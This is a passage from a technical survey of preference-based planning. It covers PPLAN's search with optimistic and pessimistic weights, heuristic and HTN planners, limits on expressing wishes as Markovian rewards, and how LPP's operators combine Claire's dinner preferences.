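|---|---|---|
| `eventually(φ)`, and φ has happened | true | true |
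| `eventually(φ)`, and φ has not happened yet | true | false |
| `always(φ)`, and φ has held so far | true | false |
| `always(φ)`, and φ has failed at some point | false | false |
| `final(φ)` | true | false |

"Not φ" is optimistically true exactly when φ is not pessimistically true, because evaluating "not φ" optimistically means assuming that φ can still fail.

However users combine their preferences, the optimistic weight of a partial plan is a lower bound on the weight of every completion. Suppose Claire extends a partial plan into a complete one. Every formula that is true of the complete plan was optimistically true of the partial one, because nothing had ruled it out. In a chain, the complete plan gets the level of the first formula it satisfies. The first optimistically true formula is either that one or an earlier one, so its level is at least as good. The operators "&" and "|"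 take the larger and the smaller of several weights, and lowering some of those weights can't raise either result. In a conditional preference, the optimistic weight is 0 as long as the condition could still turn out false. The optimistic weight also never falls as the plan grows, because further actions can only rule out possibilities.

### PPLAN's search

PPLAN keeps a list of partial plans, each with its optimistic weight, its pessimistic weight, the state it leads to and the progressed preference. It sorts the list by optimistic weight, then by pessimistic weight, then by length. At each step, it takes the first plan off the list and adds every plan that extends it by one action, up to a length of k actions. If an extended plan achieves the goal, PPLAN adds it twice, once as a partial plan that Claire might continue and once as a finished plan, with its actual weight in place of both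 estimates. The search ends when the first plan on the list achieves the goal and its optimistic and pessimistic weights are equal.

Suppose Claire's cupboard is empty. She can order a pizza by phone or drive to the store, where she could buy ingredients for crêpes. We leave out all other places and dishes, as well as the washing-up. She likes crêpes best (0) and pizza less (0.4), and she also wants to stay at home:

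(`eventually(occ(eat(crêpes)))`[0] ≫ `eventually(occ(eat(pizza)))`[0.4]) & `always(at(home))`

With a limit of two actions, the search runs as follows. The numbers in brackets are the optimistic and pessimistic weights.

| Step | Entry PPLAN takes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no actions (0, 1) | order (0, 1); drive (1, 1) |
| 2 | order (0, 1) | order, eat (0, 1); order, eat as a finished plan (0.4, 0.4); order, order (0, 1); order, drive (1, 1) |
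| 3 | order, eat (0, 1) | nothing, because it has reached the limit |
| 4 | order, order (0, 1) | nothing |
| 5 | order, eat as a finished plan (0.4, 0.4) | PPLAN returns this plan |

Once Claire leaves home, `always(at(home))` is permanently false and the optimistic weight rises to 1, so PPLAN never extends the plan that starts with driving. But before returning the pizza plan it found in step 2, PPLAN has to check two partial plans that might have turned out better.

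PPLAN always returns a *k-optimal* plan, which means that no plan with at most k actions has a lower weight. Suppose it returned a plan of weight w when another plan within the limit had a lower weight w′. The list would then contain that better plan or the beginning of it. By the lower bound, that entry's first weight would be at most w′, which would put it ahead of the returned plan. The returned plan could then not have been at the front of the list, which is where PPLAN takes it from.

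The limit k is necessary because the search might otherwise never end. If Claire wants a certain fact to hold at the end and no action can bring it about, a partial plan's optimistic weight stays at 0, the perfect score, however many actions it contains.

### Sixty dinners

Bienvenu and colleagues tested PPLAN on 60 versions of the dinner problem, which differed in the initial state, the goal and the preferences. Most of the best plans had six actions or fewer. They compared PPLAN with breadth-first search, which tries all short plans before longer ones, and depth-first search, which follows one plan as far as it can before trying another. They gave these two searches the best achievable weight in advance and stopped them at the first plan that reached it. PPLAN ran without this information, so it also had to establish that no better plan existed.

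Even so, they count 55 problems in which PPLAN expanded fewer partial plans than both breadth-first and depth-first search, often by a factor of ten or more. Their results table shows only 52 such problems. PPLAN tied with breadth-first search in three others, and in one of those three, depth-first search did slightly better than both.

PPLAN clearly lost to breadth-first search on five problems, most of which had a short best plan that didn't satisfy every preference. In one of them, PPLAN expanded 597 partial plans to return a two-action plan, while breadth-first search, which had the information it needed to stop at the right time, expanded 51. PPLAN's plans were also sometimes longer than necessary, because it compares plans by length only when they tie on both weights. For one problem, it returned a five-action plan when a two-action plan was just as good.

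Two problems needed 51,753 and 16,878 expansions, far more than the rest. The group then added simple control rules, which discard any partial plan with two drives in a row, or in which Claire cooks or orders something and doesn't eat immediately afterwards. The rules cut these numbers to 8,157 and 340, but raised the number for a third problem from 257 to 19,137. Discarding partial plans cannot delay a plan that survives, so the rules must have excluded the plan that PPLAN had found before. Control rules are hard constraints, so adding them to save time can unintentionally change which plans are available.

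These results show that the weights guide the search. But PPLAN was an experimental Prolog program, and Bienvenu and colleagues say it couldn't compete on speed with the best preference planners of the time.

### Looking ahead

PPLAN's weights show when a plan has ruled out a wish, but not when it has come closer to satisfying one. PPLAN optimistically counts a wish that begins with `eventually` as true from the start, since Claire could always satisfy it later. In the pizza example, it counts crêpes as still possible even though she can't get the ingredients without leaving home. With a limit of two actions, it removes four such entries from the list before it returns the pizza plan. With a limit of ten, it would remove 232, one for every way of ordering and eating pizzas at home.

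Baier, Fritz and colleagues illustrate the same problem in *Beyond Classical Planning* with a traveller who has a budget of $2,500. A planner that only rewrites formulas may choose a very expensive flight, leaving no money for a hotel later in the plan. To avoid this, it needs an estimate of what the rest of the plan requires.

Baier and McIlraith (2007), in *On Domain-Independent Heuristics for Planning with Qualitative Preferences*, found a way to calculate such estimates for LPP. They first turn the whole preference into a single chain. For the pizza example, the chain is

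(*crêpes* ∧ *home*)[0] ≫ (*pizza* ∧ *home*)[0.4]

where each name abbreviates the corresponding formula. This step can make a preference exponentially longer if it contains many "&" operators.

Next, they translate each temporal formula into a finite automaton and add the automaton's state to the description of the world, as Brafman and colleagues later did for rewards. They took this technique from Baier and McIlraith's earlier paper, *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search*, where it often outperformed a planner based on progression by orders of magnitude. The automata turn a wish about the whole evening into a wish about its last state, so the planner can use methods for ordinary goals to estimate how far it is from a state that satisfies the wish.

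The estimate comes from a simplified problem in which actions make facts true but never false. A fact that already holds has an estimate of 0. For any other fact, the planner takes each action that produces it, adds 1 to the sum of the estimates for everything that action needs, and keeps the lowest result. For crêpes, the estimate is 1 for being at the store, 2 for having the ingredients, 3 for having the crêpes on the table and 4 for eating them. The real plan takes five actions because Claire also has to drive home, but in the simplified problem she is still at home after driving to the store. The estimate for eating pizza is 2 at first and 1 once she has ordered, so the planner can now recognise progress.

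The simplified problem also gives a better lower bound than the optimistic weight. If no store sold ingredients for crêpes, the user could not have crêpes even in the simplified problem, and the bound would rise from 0 to 0.4. The bound is still valid because removing obstacles never makes a wish unachievable.

Their planner, HPlan-QP, uses the distances to find a first plan quickly, then looks for better ones, discarding every partial plan whose lower bound is no better than the best plan so far. They tried four ways of ordering the search. Two give priority to the goal and two to the preferences. Within each pair, one aims for the best alternative in the chain and the other for the easiest. The table shows how many partial plans the planners expanded on some of the dinner problems.

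| Problem | PPLAN | Goal first, then best alternative | Best alternative first, then goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 171 | 11,617 | 24 |
| 17 | 13,787 | 12 | 7 |
| 20 | over 20,000 | 22 | 9 |
| 22 | over 20,000 | 30 | 145 |

In all six problems where PPLAN needed more than 20,000 expansions, HPlan-QP needed between 3 and 145 when it aimed for the best alternative first. Baier and McIlraith suggest that goal-first searches do badly on problems like number 13 because, once Claire is at home and full, they avoid any action that takes her out again, even if it would satisfy a preference. The comparison favours HPlan-QP, however, because its counts stop when it finds the best plan, while PPLAN's also include proving that no better plan exists. HPlan-QP usually needs further expansions for that proof.

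The Toronto group also built a related planner, HPlan-P, for the 2006 International Planning Competition, which used PDDL3, a language that scores plans with a numeric formula. At the 2006 ICAPS *Workshop on Preferences and Soft Constraints in Planning*, they described a lower bound like PPLAN's. The bound counts a wish as achievable if its automaton can still reach an accepting state. Bienvenu and colleagues report that PPLAN's evaluation function was the best guide in one of six competition domains, and that HPlan-P also used it to discard inferior partial plans. Baier's *A heuristic search approach to planning with temporally extended preferences* (2008) reports that the method can find optimal plans without a limit on their length.

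### What the computation requires

The progression rules replace "for some x" and "for all x" with lists of cases, so PPLAN needs a finite list of objects. This weakens one argument for a first-order language. For example, the wish for a direct flight can be written as `∃x eventually(occ(book(x)) ∧ direct(x))`. PPLAN expands the quantifier at the first step, so the result leaves out any flight found later on a website. Moving the quantifier inside, as in `eventually(∃x (occ(book(x)) ∧ direct(x)))`, would help in principle, because progression keeps a copy of that formula with the quantifier intact. Bienvenu and colleagues believe progression could handle quantifiers without expanding them, at least for some formulas, but they leave this to future work.

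The planner also relies on LPP's assumption that the axioms describe the initial situation completely. Without this assumption, the proof that progression preserves meaning fails for formulas that contain "not".

Formulas with nested operators can also grow exponentially, because the rules for `always`, `eventually` and `until` keep the old formula next to the rewritten one. PPLAN limits this growth by simplifying the formula after each step, as we did when we dropped the alternative in which Claire cooks again.

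Finding the best plan is hard in the worst case, even with short formulas. Even deciding whether an ordinary planning problem has any solution is *PSPACE-complete* when the problem has no variables, only a finite number of facts that can be true or false. This means that a program can decide it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and that it is as hard as any other problem with this property. No known method solves all such problems in polynomial time.

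Bienvenu and colleagues argue that checking whether a plan is optimal under LPP is also PSPACE-complete, so preferences do not move planning into a harder complexity class. They start from the fact that any better plan must satisfy one of finitely many combinations of formulas. Under Claire's original food and time preferences, for example, the crêpes plan has a weight of 0.5. A better plan must have her eat spaghetti or pizza, and either order take-out or cook without leaving home. Checking optimality therefore reduces to checking whether some plan satisfies a given temporal formula.

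Without temporal formulas, a program can check whether a goal state is reachable in 2ⁿ steps by guessing a state halfway and checking each half in the same way. It never stores the whole plan, which may be exponentially long. Temporal formulas complicate this because a plan may have to visit the same state twice. For example, Claire's kitchen is clean both before she cooks and after she washes up. The program can handle this by adding to each state the formulas that remain to be satisfied and searching among these larger states, which still takes only polynomial memory.

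If plans are limited to polynomially many actions, deciding whether any plan satisfies a formula is NP-complete. Checking a given plan takes polynomial time.

### Preferences about how to carry out tasks

The control rules in the dinner experiment reduced the search by excluding most plans from the start. *Hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning does this more systematically. The modeller writes methods for breaking large tasks into smaller ones, and the planner considers only plans that follow these methods. For instance, arranging a trip consists of arranging transport, accommodation and local travel. One method for arranging transport is to book a flight and then pay for it.

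*On Planning with Preferences in HTN* (Sohrabi and McIlraith, 2009) extends LPP to HTN tasks. In the resulting language, LPH, a traveller can say that she prefers to arrange transport by car rather than by plane, or to reserve a hotel before arranging transport. A task usually takes several actions, so the paper adds actions that mark its start and end, and a formula can refer to either one.

Their planner, HTNPref, uses optimistic weights as PPLAN does, but extends partial plans only as the methods allow. They compared it with SHOP2, an HTN planner without preferences of this kind, which had to generate every permitted plan for them to find the best one. HTNPref was faster on every problem except the easiest in each of two domains, passenger flights and parcel deliveries. In one delivery problem, SHOP2 generated more than 35,000 plans before running out of time at 15 minutes, while HTNPref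 found the best plan in 0.65 seconds after expanding 38 partial plans. A planner that must generate every plan is a weak baseline, but Sohrabi and McIlraith knew of no other planner that combined methods with preferences of this kind.

A later planner, HTNPlan-P, applies the idea to PDDL3's numeric scores. Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith (2009), in *HTN Planning with Preferences*, chose to keep preferences separate from the methods, partly because the same small step can serve different tasks. A traveller may want to pay for a rental car with a card that includes insurance and for a flight with one that earns points, although paying is the same action in both tasks. Keeping preferences separate also lets many users share the same methods. In all but a few cases, HTNPlan-P's plans were at least as good as those of HPlan-P and SGPlan5, two of the best preference planners from the 2006 competition.

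### Planners since 2025

Recent planners still involve PPLAN's trade-off between guaranteeing the best plan and searching faster. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* lets users assign a penalty to each fallback. Its planner uses an estimate that may overstate the remaining cost, so it may not find the best path. In one test, it found an optimal path with 93.5% less time and 93.2% less memory than a search without an estimate. In another, the savings were similar, but the path was only close to optimal.

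Other work deals with environments that may not respond as the agent expects. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) arranges temporal goals in tiers, each more demanding than the last. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) considers cases where no strategy can guarantee all of a user's goals at once, and reports that its prototype scales well. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) combines all the goals in one automaton and ranks its states, then compares histories by the states in which they end. All three papers cover richer environments than PPLAN, but their temporal logic has no variables, so expressing a wish about "some restaurant" again requires listing the restaurants.

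*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to handle temporal constraints without listing every possible action. In one of its examples, a robot can pick up a tower of two blocks. Existing methods write out a separate action for every ordered pair of blocks, which makes 9,900 actions for 100 blocks. The new methods add the necessary conditions to the general action instead. On problems from the latest planning competition, they produced descriptions that were orders of magnitude shorter, and planning was about as successful as with existing methods.

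These methods require every plan to satisfy every constraint, so they handle requirements rather than preferences. If the alternatives in an LPP chain use only the kinds of constraint these methods support, a program could try the alternatives one at a time, starting with the best. But it would have to prove that no plan ends with crêpes before trying pizza.

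## Whether history can simply be added to the state

PPLAN records a plan's past in a formula that it rewrites after every action, and a reward machine records it in an extra state. A defender of Markovian rewards can cite both as evidence that Claire's wishes caused trouble only because the state left out some facts, and that a number for each step is enough once those facts are added. To judge this argument, we need to know what rewards can't express while the state stays fixed, and what drawbacks changing the state has.

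### Two different meals on two evenings

Claire again orders pizza or noodles on each of two evenings and wants two different meals. When the state was the same on both evenings, Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom ruled out a Markovian reward. Now suppose the state records which evening it is, but still not what she ate before. The designer then has more freedom, because the same meal can earn different rewards on different evenings.

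Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for pizza and noodles on the first evening, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards for pizza and noodles on the second, with any discount already included.

| First evening | Second evening | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| pizza | noodles | x₁ + y₂ |
| noodles | pizza | x₂ + y₁ |
| pizza | pizza | x₁ + y₁ |
| noodles | noodles | x₂ + y₂ |

The totals of the two varied plans add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do the totals of the two repetitive plans. If both varied plans were strictly better than both repetitive ones, the varied plans' sum would have to be larger. So no choice of rewards can express this preference.

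A reward that favours just one of the varied plans can fail Claire if she can't follow that plan. Suppose pizza earns 1 on the first evening, noodles earn 1 on the second and everything else earns 0. Pizza followed by noodles has the highest total, so she gets two different meals. But if the pizza place is closed on the first evening and she has to order noodles, the same reward leads her to order noodles again on the second evening, when pizza would have given her the variety she wanted.

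### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, derive a general result from this kind of example. They imagine a designer who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent through a reward, in an environment whose states she can't change. The task can take one of three forms:

- *A set of acceptable policies.* The reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.
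- *A partial order on policies.* The reward must give the policies values, measured from the starting state, that agree with the order.
- *A partial order on histories* of a fixed length. The returns of the histories must agree with the order.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that for each form of task "there exist (E, T) pairs for which no Markov reward function realizes T", where E is an environment and T is a task. This does not imply that every environment has inexpressible tasks. If Claire has only one meal to choose, for example, numbers can express any ranking of the meals.

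The proof uses an environment with two states and two actions, in which the agent should choose each action in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues compare this to XOR, the logical "exclusive or". Claire's wish for variety has the same structure, with evenings as states and meals as actions. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no reward makes exactly the four one-direction policies optimal.

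Abel and colleagues also give a test for whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weight of each state and action is the discounted number of times the policy is likely to use that action there. Every requirement that one policy be better than another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program, a standard method for such inequalities, looks for rewards that satisfy them all by the largest possible margin ε. For Claire's two evenings, two of the inequalities are enough:

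- Pizza then noodles must beat pizza twice, so y₂ − y₁ ≥ ε.
- Noodles then pizza must beat noodles twice, so y₁ − y₂ ≥ ε.

Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε. The margin can't be positive, so no reward exists.

The test takes polynomial time in the size of the environment and the task, and it produces a suitable reward whenever one exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. However, the result applies to one environment at a time. Abel and colleagues show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore have no reward to give it, while a temporal formula has the same meaning in every environment.

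To find out how common such tasks are, they sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and ran the test on each set. The environments were small, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward, and the share of sets with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So inexpressible tasks aren't limited to specially constructed examples. But four states and three actions allow 81 policies, and a random selection of these may not match anything a person would want, so the experiment doesn't show how many of Claire's wishes would fail.

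### Driving in the snow

Some wishes that look temporal have an obvious Markovian reward. "Never drive in the snow" applies to the whole plan, but the current state and action are enough to detect each violation, so the designer can subtract 10 every time Claire drives while it is snowing.

This reward penalizes two violations twice as much as one. Suppose Claire has already driven to the restaurant in the snow and has to get home, and that the unpleasantness of walking carries a penalty of 6. Driving home would add a penalty of 10 under this reward, so she walks. Under the original wish, she has already failed and driving home makes things no worse, so she drives. In the language of Bienvenu and colleagues, both ways of getting home give the wish a weight of 1.

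Either reading could be right. If Claire is worried about accidents, each drive adds to the risk, so a penalty per drive makes sense. If she has promised somebody not to drive in the snow, a single drive breaks the promise. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to postpone a violation, although "never" applies equally to early and late violations. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 shrinks to about 3.5 if the violation is ten steps away.

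The two readings lead to the same plan as long as a plan without violations exists and the penalty is large enough to make it the best one. Otherwise, for an all-or-nothing wish, the state must also record whether Claire has already driven in the snow, so that the reward can penalize only her first drive in the snow.

Abel and colleagues discuss a similar case, which we can again translate into meals. If Claire wants pizza on at least one of two evenings, a reward of 1 per pizza puts all three acceptable plans above noodles on both evenings, but it also puts two pizzas above one. No Markovian reward on the evening alone makes the three acceptable plans equally good and better than noodles on both evenings. Abel and colleagues therefore also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one.

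### When a finite memory is enough

These results assume that we can't change what the state includes. Gaon and Brafman (2019) consider adding information to the state until the rewards become Markovian, and write in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* that "except for pathological cases, this is always possible." The added information is usually a memory with finitely many states, such as the state of an automaton. Adding it leaves the original transition probabilities unchanged, as in Bacchus and colleagues' expanded MDPs, and *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the pair of state and memory is Markovian.

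Whether a finite memory can exist depends on the wish. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023), a study of fairness over time, establishes exactly which wishes allow one. In one of its examples, an agency distributes 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries over four months. It can send 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B, or 10,000 a month to each throughout. Both plans end with 40,000 doses in each country, but under the first plan B waits two months for any vaccine. To judge fairness every month, we need to know how much each country has received so far, which the current shipment doesn't show.

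Alamdari and colleagues use a function of the history to describe how well each person or country has done. They prove that a finite memory can make this function Markovian if and only if the function takes finitely many values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that produce it.

Comparing two counts that can grow without limit fails this test. Suppose Claire wants to cook exactly as often as she orders take-out, over a period of no fixed length, and the memory has ten states. Consider the eleven histories in which she has cooked on 0, 1, 2, … or 10 evenings and done nothing else. At least two of them, say those with three and seven evenings, must leave the memory in the same state. If she then orders take-out on three evenings in each, the first history is balanced and the second is not, but the memory is again in the same state for both, so the reward is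 the same too. The argument works for any finite number of memory states.

If these are the pathological cases, they include ordinary wishes for equal shares. But they aren't a reason to prefer LPP over rewards, because with finitely many objects, LPP's temporal formulas translate into finite automata, which can't compare unlimited counts either.

The limit also matters less in practice than in theory. Over thirty evenings, the difference between the two counts has only 61 possible values. Alamdari and colleagues make the same point about policies that run for a limited time. In their example, where three children share 24 doughnuts, 2,925 combinations of counts cover everything that can happen. A small change to the wish can also remove the limit. If no child may ever be more than one doughnut ahead of another, eight memory states are enough for any number of doughnuts. Seven record which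 children are currently ahead, and one records that the rule has been broken.

### The size of the memory

Even a finite memory can be too large to use. Suppose Claire can cook 20 dishes. The table shows how much memory some of her wishes require if each is either fully satisfied or not satisfied at all.

| Wish | What the memory records | Memory states |
|---|---|---|
| Never drive in the snow | whether she has done so | 2 |
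| Never cook the same dish twice in a row | the last dish, or that she has failed | 22 |
| Never cook the same dish twice | every dish so far, or that she has failed | 1,048,577 |
| Cook as often as she orders take-out | the difference between the counts | no finite number |

The second and third wishes sound much alike, but one needs almost 50,000 times as much memory as the other. In LPP, the third is

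`¬∃x eventually(occ(cook(x)) ∧ next(eventually(occ(cook(x)))))`

This formula is the same length for 20 dishes as for 200. When a program replaces the quantifier with a list of cases, each additional dish roughly doubles the number of memory states. First-order reward machines like those of FORM shorten the specification without reducing the number of memory states.

Tracking several wishes at once multiplies the number of states. Lenaers and van Otterlo (2021), in *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds*, warn that the combined model grows quickly with the number of formulas and may not scale. If ten wishes each need a three-state automaton, the environment can end up with 3^10, or 59,049, times as many states.

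How much the extra states matter depends on the method. Value iteration stores a number for every state, so it has to handle all of them. A planner that searches forward creates only the states it reaches, and it can describe a set of dishes with 20 yes-or-no facts. Over three evenings, Claire can produce only 1,351 of the roughly one million possible sets.

A learning agent also needs a way to work out what to remember about its history. In Gaon and Brafman's method, the agent stores histories that earned a reward and histories that didn't, infers an automaton that separates them, and adds the automaton's state to its own. They prove that one version converges to an optimal policy if finite automata can describe the reward conditions and the agent keeps trying every action. But in this version the agent has to test particular histories by acting them out, which may take many attempts when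 outcomes are uncertain.

Telling the agent which part of the state is memory also helps. Alamdari and colleagues simulated a shop that bakes one doughnut at a time for five customers. Two of their agents stored the same counts of doughnuts received. One treated the counts as ordinary facts about the world, while the other was given the rule for updating them, so it could also learn from counterfactual experiences, as agents with reward machines do. The second agent distributed the doughnuts more fairly. Adding history to the state without identifying it as memory may therefore make the reward Markovian but leave out information that would speed up learning.

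### Forgetting the past to save memory

Another way to limit the memory is to let old events fade. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, study an agent that divides goods among n people and remembers the total benefit Zᵢ that each person i has received. If each benefit u lies between 0 and 1 and we round totals to the nearest tenth, then after 100 steps the memory needs about 1,000 levels per person. For ten people, that makes 10³⁰ combinations, and the number keeps growing. Kumar and Yeoh instead update the memory by

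Zᵢ(t) = γₚ · Zᵢ(t − 1) + uᵢ(t)

where γₚ is a discount on the past. With γₚ = 0.9, no total can exceed 10, so about 100 levels per person are enough however long the process runs. Ten people still have 10²⁰ combinations, which is far too many for a table, but a neural network can work with ten numbers that stay within a fixed range.

They tested this with ten people and two items to give away at each step. Two of the people usually valued the items more than the others did, so an agent that looked only at current benefits would keep favouring them. The agent with undiscounted totals learned to share fairly when episodes lasted up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents with discounted totals learned to share fairly at every length. Every agent trained for a million steps, which is only about 100 of the longest episodes. Having so few episodes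 makes the task harder, but equally so for all the agents.

The discount solves the computational problem by changing the specified preference. With γₚ = 0.99, a benefit loses half its weight after 69 steps. Kumar and Yeoh defend this with evidence that people give less weight to distant events when they judge fairness. They also argue that full memory can be unfair. If Alice is alone for ten steps and Bob then joins, an agent with full memory may give Bob everything until he catches up. But they accept that full memory is appropriate when the aim is to correct old inequalities, as in long-term funding of health care or education. In those cases, discounting the past gives up part of what the user asked for.

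### The smallest state that preserves a preference

Instead of forgetting what is inconvenient, we can ask which parts of the past make no difference to the user. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, answers this for decisions over a fixed number of steps. In his construction, two histories count as the same if they meet three conditions:

1. They end in the same physical state.
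2. The user gives the same value to any plan for the future, whichever of the two histories came before it.
3. If the same next step extends both, the two longer histories again count as the same.

The third condition ensures that a program can update the compressed state without going back to the full history.

In Claire's treat example, her first take-out meal earns 9 and each later one earns 1. Even if the kitchen is dirty in both cases, a history with a treat and one without must remain separate, because ordering take-out next earns 1 if she has had her treat and 9 if she hasn't. Histories in which she had her treat on Monday or Tuesday can merge, since the day makes no difference to anything she does later. The state therefore needs only one yes-or-no fact about her treat, which is whether she has had it.

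The compressed state can take infinitely many values. In one of Haskell's examples, a person enjoys consumption only to the extent that it exceeds a habit, and the habit moves towards whatever she consumes. Suppose the new habit is the average of the old habit and current consumption, and she starts with a habit of 4. If she consumes 4 and then 8, her habit stays at 4 and then rises to 6. If she consumes 8 and then 6, her habit rises to 6 and stays there. Both histories lead to the same habit, so she will value every future plan the same way after either one, and this single number can replace the whole history.

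Haskell proves that no smaller state allows the same step-by-step evaluation. If the options open to the user also depend only on this state, then under some technical conditions a Bellman equation holds, and the policy it produces is optimal even among policies that use the full history.

The theorem requires Claire's preferences to be consistent over time. If she will prefer one plan to another whatever happens next, she must not prefer the other plan now. Her rule of accepting at most a 50% chance of a dirty kitchen violates this condition, because before the coin flip she prefers the plan with spaghetti, but once the coin has landed on spaghetti she prefers pizza.

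Haskell's construction also suggests that adding history to the state doesn't remove the need for preferences over histories, because it derives the state from the user's preferences over whole histories. Bacchus and colleagues' program likewise needed a formula before it could determine what the state had to record. Someone who picks the extra facts by hand also has to know what the user wants, even if she never writes it down.

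### When the state is the whole transcript

The full history can always serve as the state, though it gets longer at every step. Agents built on large language models, which are programs trained to produce text, come close to doing this. At each step, such an agent typically reads a transcript of the user's request, its earlier actions and their results. If we call this transcript the state, any reward that depends only on the recorded history is Markovian by construction. An agent that orders Claire's dinners can earn a reward of 1 for ordering something different from last night, because last night's order is in the transcript.

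But a Markovian reward makes planning easier only if states recur. A transcript grows with every step, so it never recurs within a task and hardly ever recurs between tasks. With ten possible actions and ten possible results at each step, there are 10⁴⁰ possible transcripts after 20 steps. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markovian rewards instead of rewards on histories.

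The agent therefore has to generalise between transcripts it has never seen. A transcript in which the pizza arrived at 7:02 and one in which it arrived at 7:05 are different states, and the agent has to learn that the difference doesn't matter to Claire. In effect, it must learn which histories to merge, something Haskell's construction derives from her preferences. If the transcript becomes too long and a program shortens or summarises it, the state may again omit the fact on which the reward depends.

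### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about who controls the state. The wish for two different meals can be expressed as a Markovian reward if the modeller can add last night's meal to the state, but not if the state comes from a robot's sensors or from software that nobody may change. Both results are theorems, so experiments can't decide between them.

Evidence could show how often history matters in practice. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of policies, but researchers could collect wishes from people who would use a household robot or a travel planner, write each wish as a formula, and compute the smallest memory it needs. If nearly all of them needed only a few extra states, the defenders of rewards would be right to treat history as a modelling detail. If many required remembering large sets or counts, planners would have to work with histories more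 directly or settle for approximations.

In a second test, one group of people could express the same wishes by choosing facts to add to the state and assigning rewards, and another by writing temporal formulas. Researchers could then show each group the resulting plans and count how often it got what it wanted. If the first group did as well as the second, there would be little reason to give users a language for histories.

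## Whether ranked levels say anything numbers do not

LPP's temporal formulas describe histories, and its levels describe how good the alternatives are. The two features are independent, since a user could attach rewards to the same formulas. Bienvenu and colleagues chose levels as an alternative to numeric utilities, but they write Claire's levels as numbers from 0 to 1, and one of their ways of combining preferences adds those numbers. Whether levels avoid numbers depends on how a planner uses them.

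### One set of levels, several orders

Claire has two preferences, P10 about food and P11 about time and trouble. The operator "&" gives a plan the larger of its two weights. Aggregated preferences, the last layer of LPP, offer three other ways to combine a list of preferences:

- `lex` compares two plans on the first preference in the list, and moves on to the next only if they tie.
- `leximin` sorts each plan's weights from best to worst and compares the sorted lists, starting with the best weight.
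- `sum` adds each plan's weights, and the lower total wins.

| Plan | Food | Trouble | Sorted for `leximin` | `sum` | "&" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁: crêpes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| s₂: spaghetti at home | 0 | 0.9 | 0, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| s₃: restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 0, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| s₄: take-out | 0.4 | 0 | 0, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If food comes first in the list, the orders are as follows.

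| Combination | From best to worst |
|---|---|
| `lex` | s₃, s₂, s₄, s₁ |
| `leximin` | s₄, s₃, s₂, s₁ |
| `sum` | s₄, then s₁ and s₃ tied, then s₂ |
| "&" | s₄, s₁, s₃, s₂ |

The crêpes plan comes second, joint second or last depending on the operator, although its levels never change. Much of Claire's preference therefore lies in the choice of operator.

The name `leximin` can mislead, because in economics it usually refers to an egalitarian rule that compares outcomes first by how the worst-off person fares. LPP's version compares plans first by the wish each satisfies best. It ranks a plan with weights of 0 and 1 above one with weights of 0.1 and 0.1, even though the first plan fails one wish completely. The egalitarian rule would rank Claire's dinners in the same order as "&". The two versions agree when no wish is partly satisfied, because both then rank plans by the number of wishes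 satisfied.

### Changing the labels

We can test whether a rule depends on the size of the levels by changing the numbers while keeping their order. For example, we can square every level in both preferences, or take every square root. Either change leaves 0 and 1 as they are. The operators "&", "|", `lex` and `leximin` use only the order of the levels, so they rank the plans as before. `sum` also uses their sizes, so its ranking can change.

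| Plan | Sum of levels | Sum of squares | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-out | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Crêpes | 0.7 | 0.29 | 1.15 |
| Restaurant | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Spaghetti at home | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Crêpes come second with squares and last with square roots. Anyone who uses `sum` therefore has to supply levels whose gaps are meaningful, which makes the preference quantitative. Bienvenu and colleagues accept this and allow `sum` only when the levels can be added, which rules out Claire's "good" and "bad".

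If we raise the level for crêpes in P10 from 0.5 to 0.8 and leave the other preference alone, Claire's order of foods stays the same. But under "&" the crêpes plan now has a weight of 0.8, so the restaurant, at 0.7, overtakes it. Under `leximin`, the restaurant similarly overtakes take-out if pizza moves to 0.8 and crêpes to 0.9. Only `lex` is unaffected by such changes, because it never compares a level for food with a level for trouble.

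| Combination | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|
| `lex` | an order for each wish, and an order of importance among the wishes |
| "&", "\|", `leximin` | levels that she can compare across wishes |
| `sum` | levels whose gaps she can compare across wishes |

So "&" does not depend on how much worse 0.7 is than 0.5. But Claire does have to mean that a restaurant is worse in terms of trouble than crêpes are in terms of food. This is less information than a numeric utility requires, but more than two separate rankings provide.

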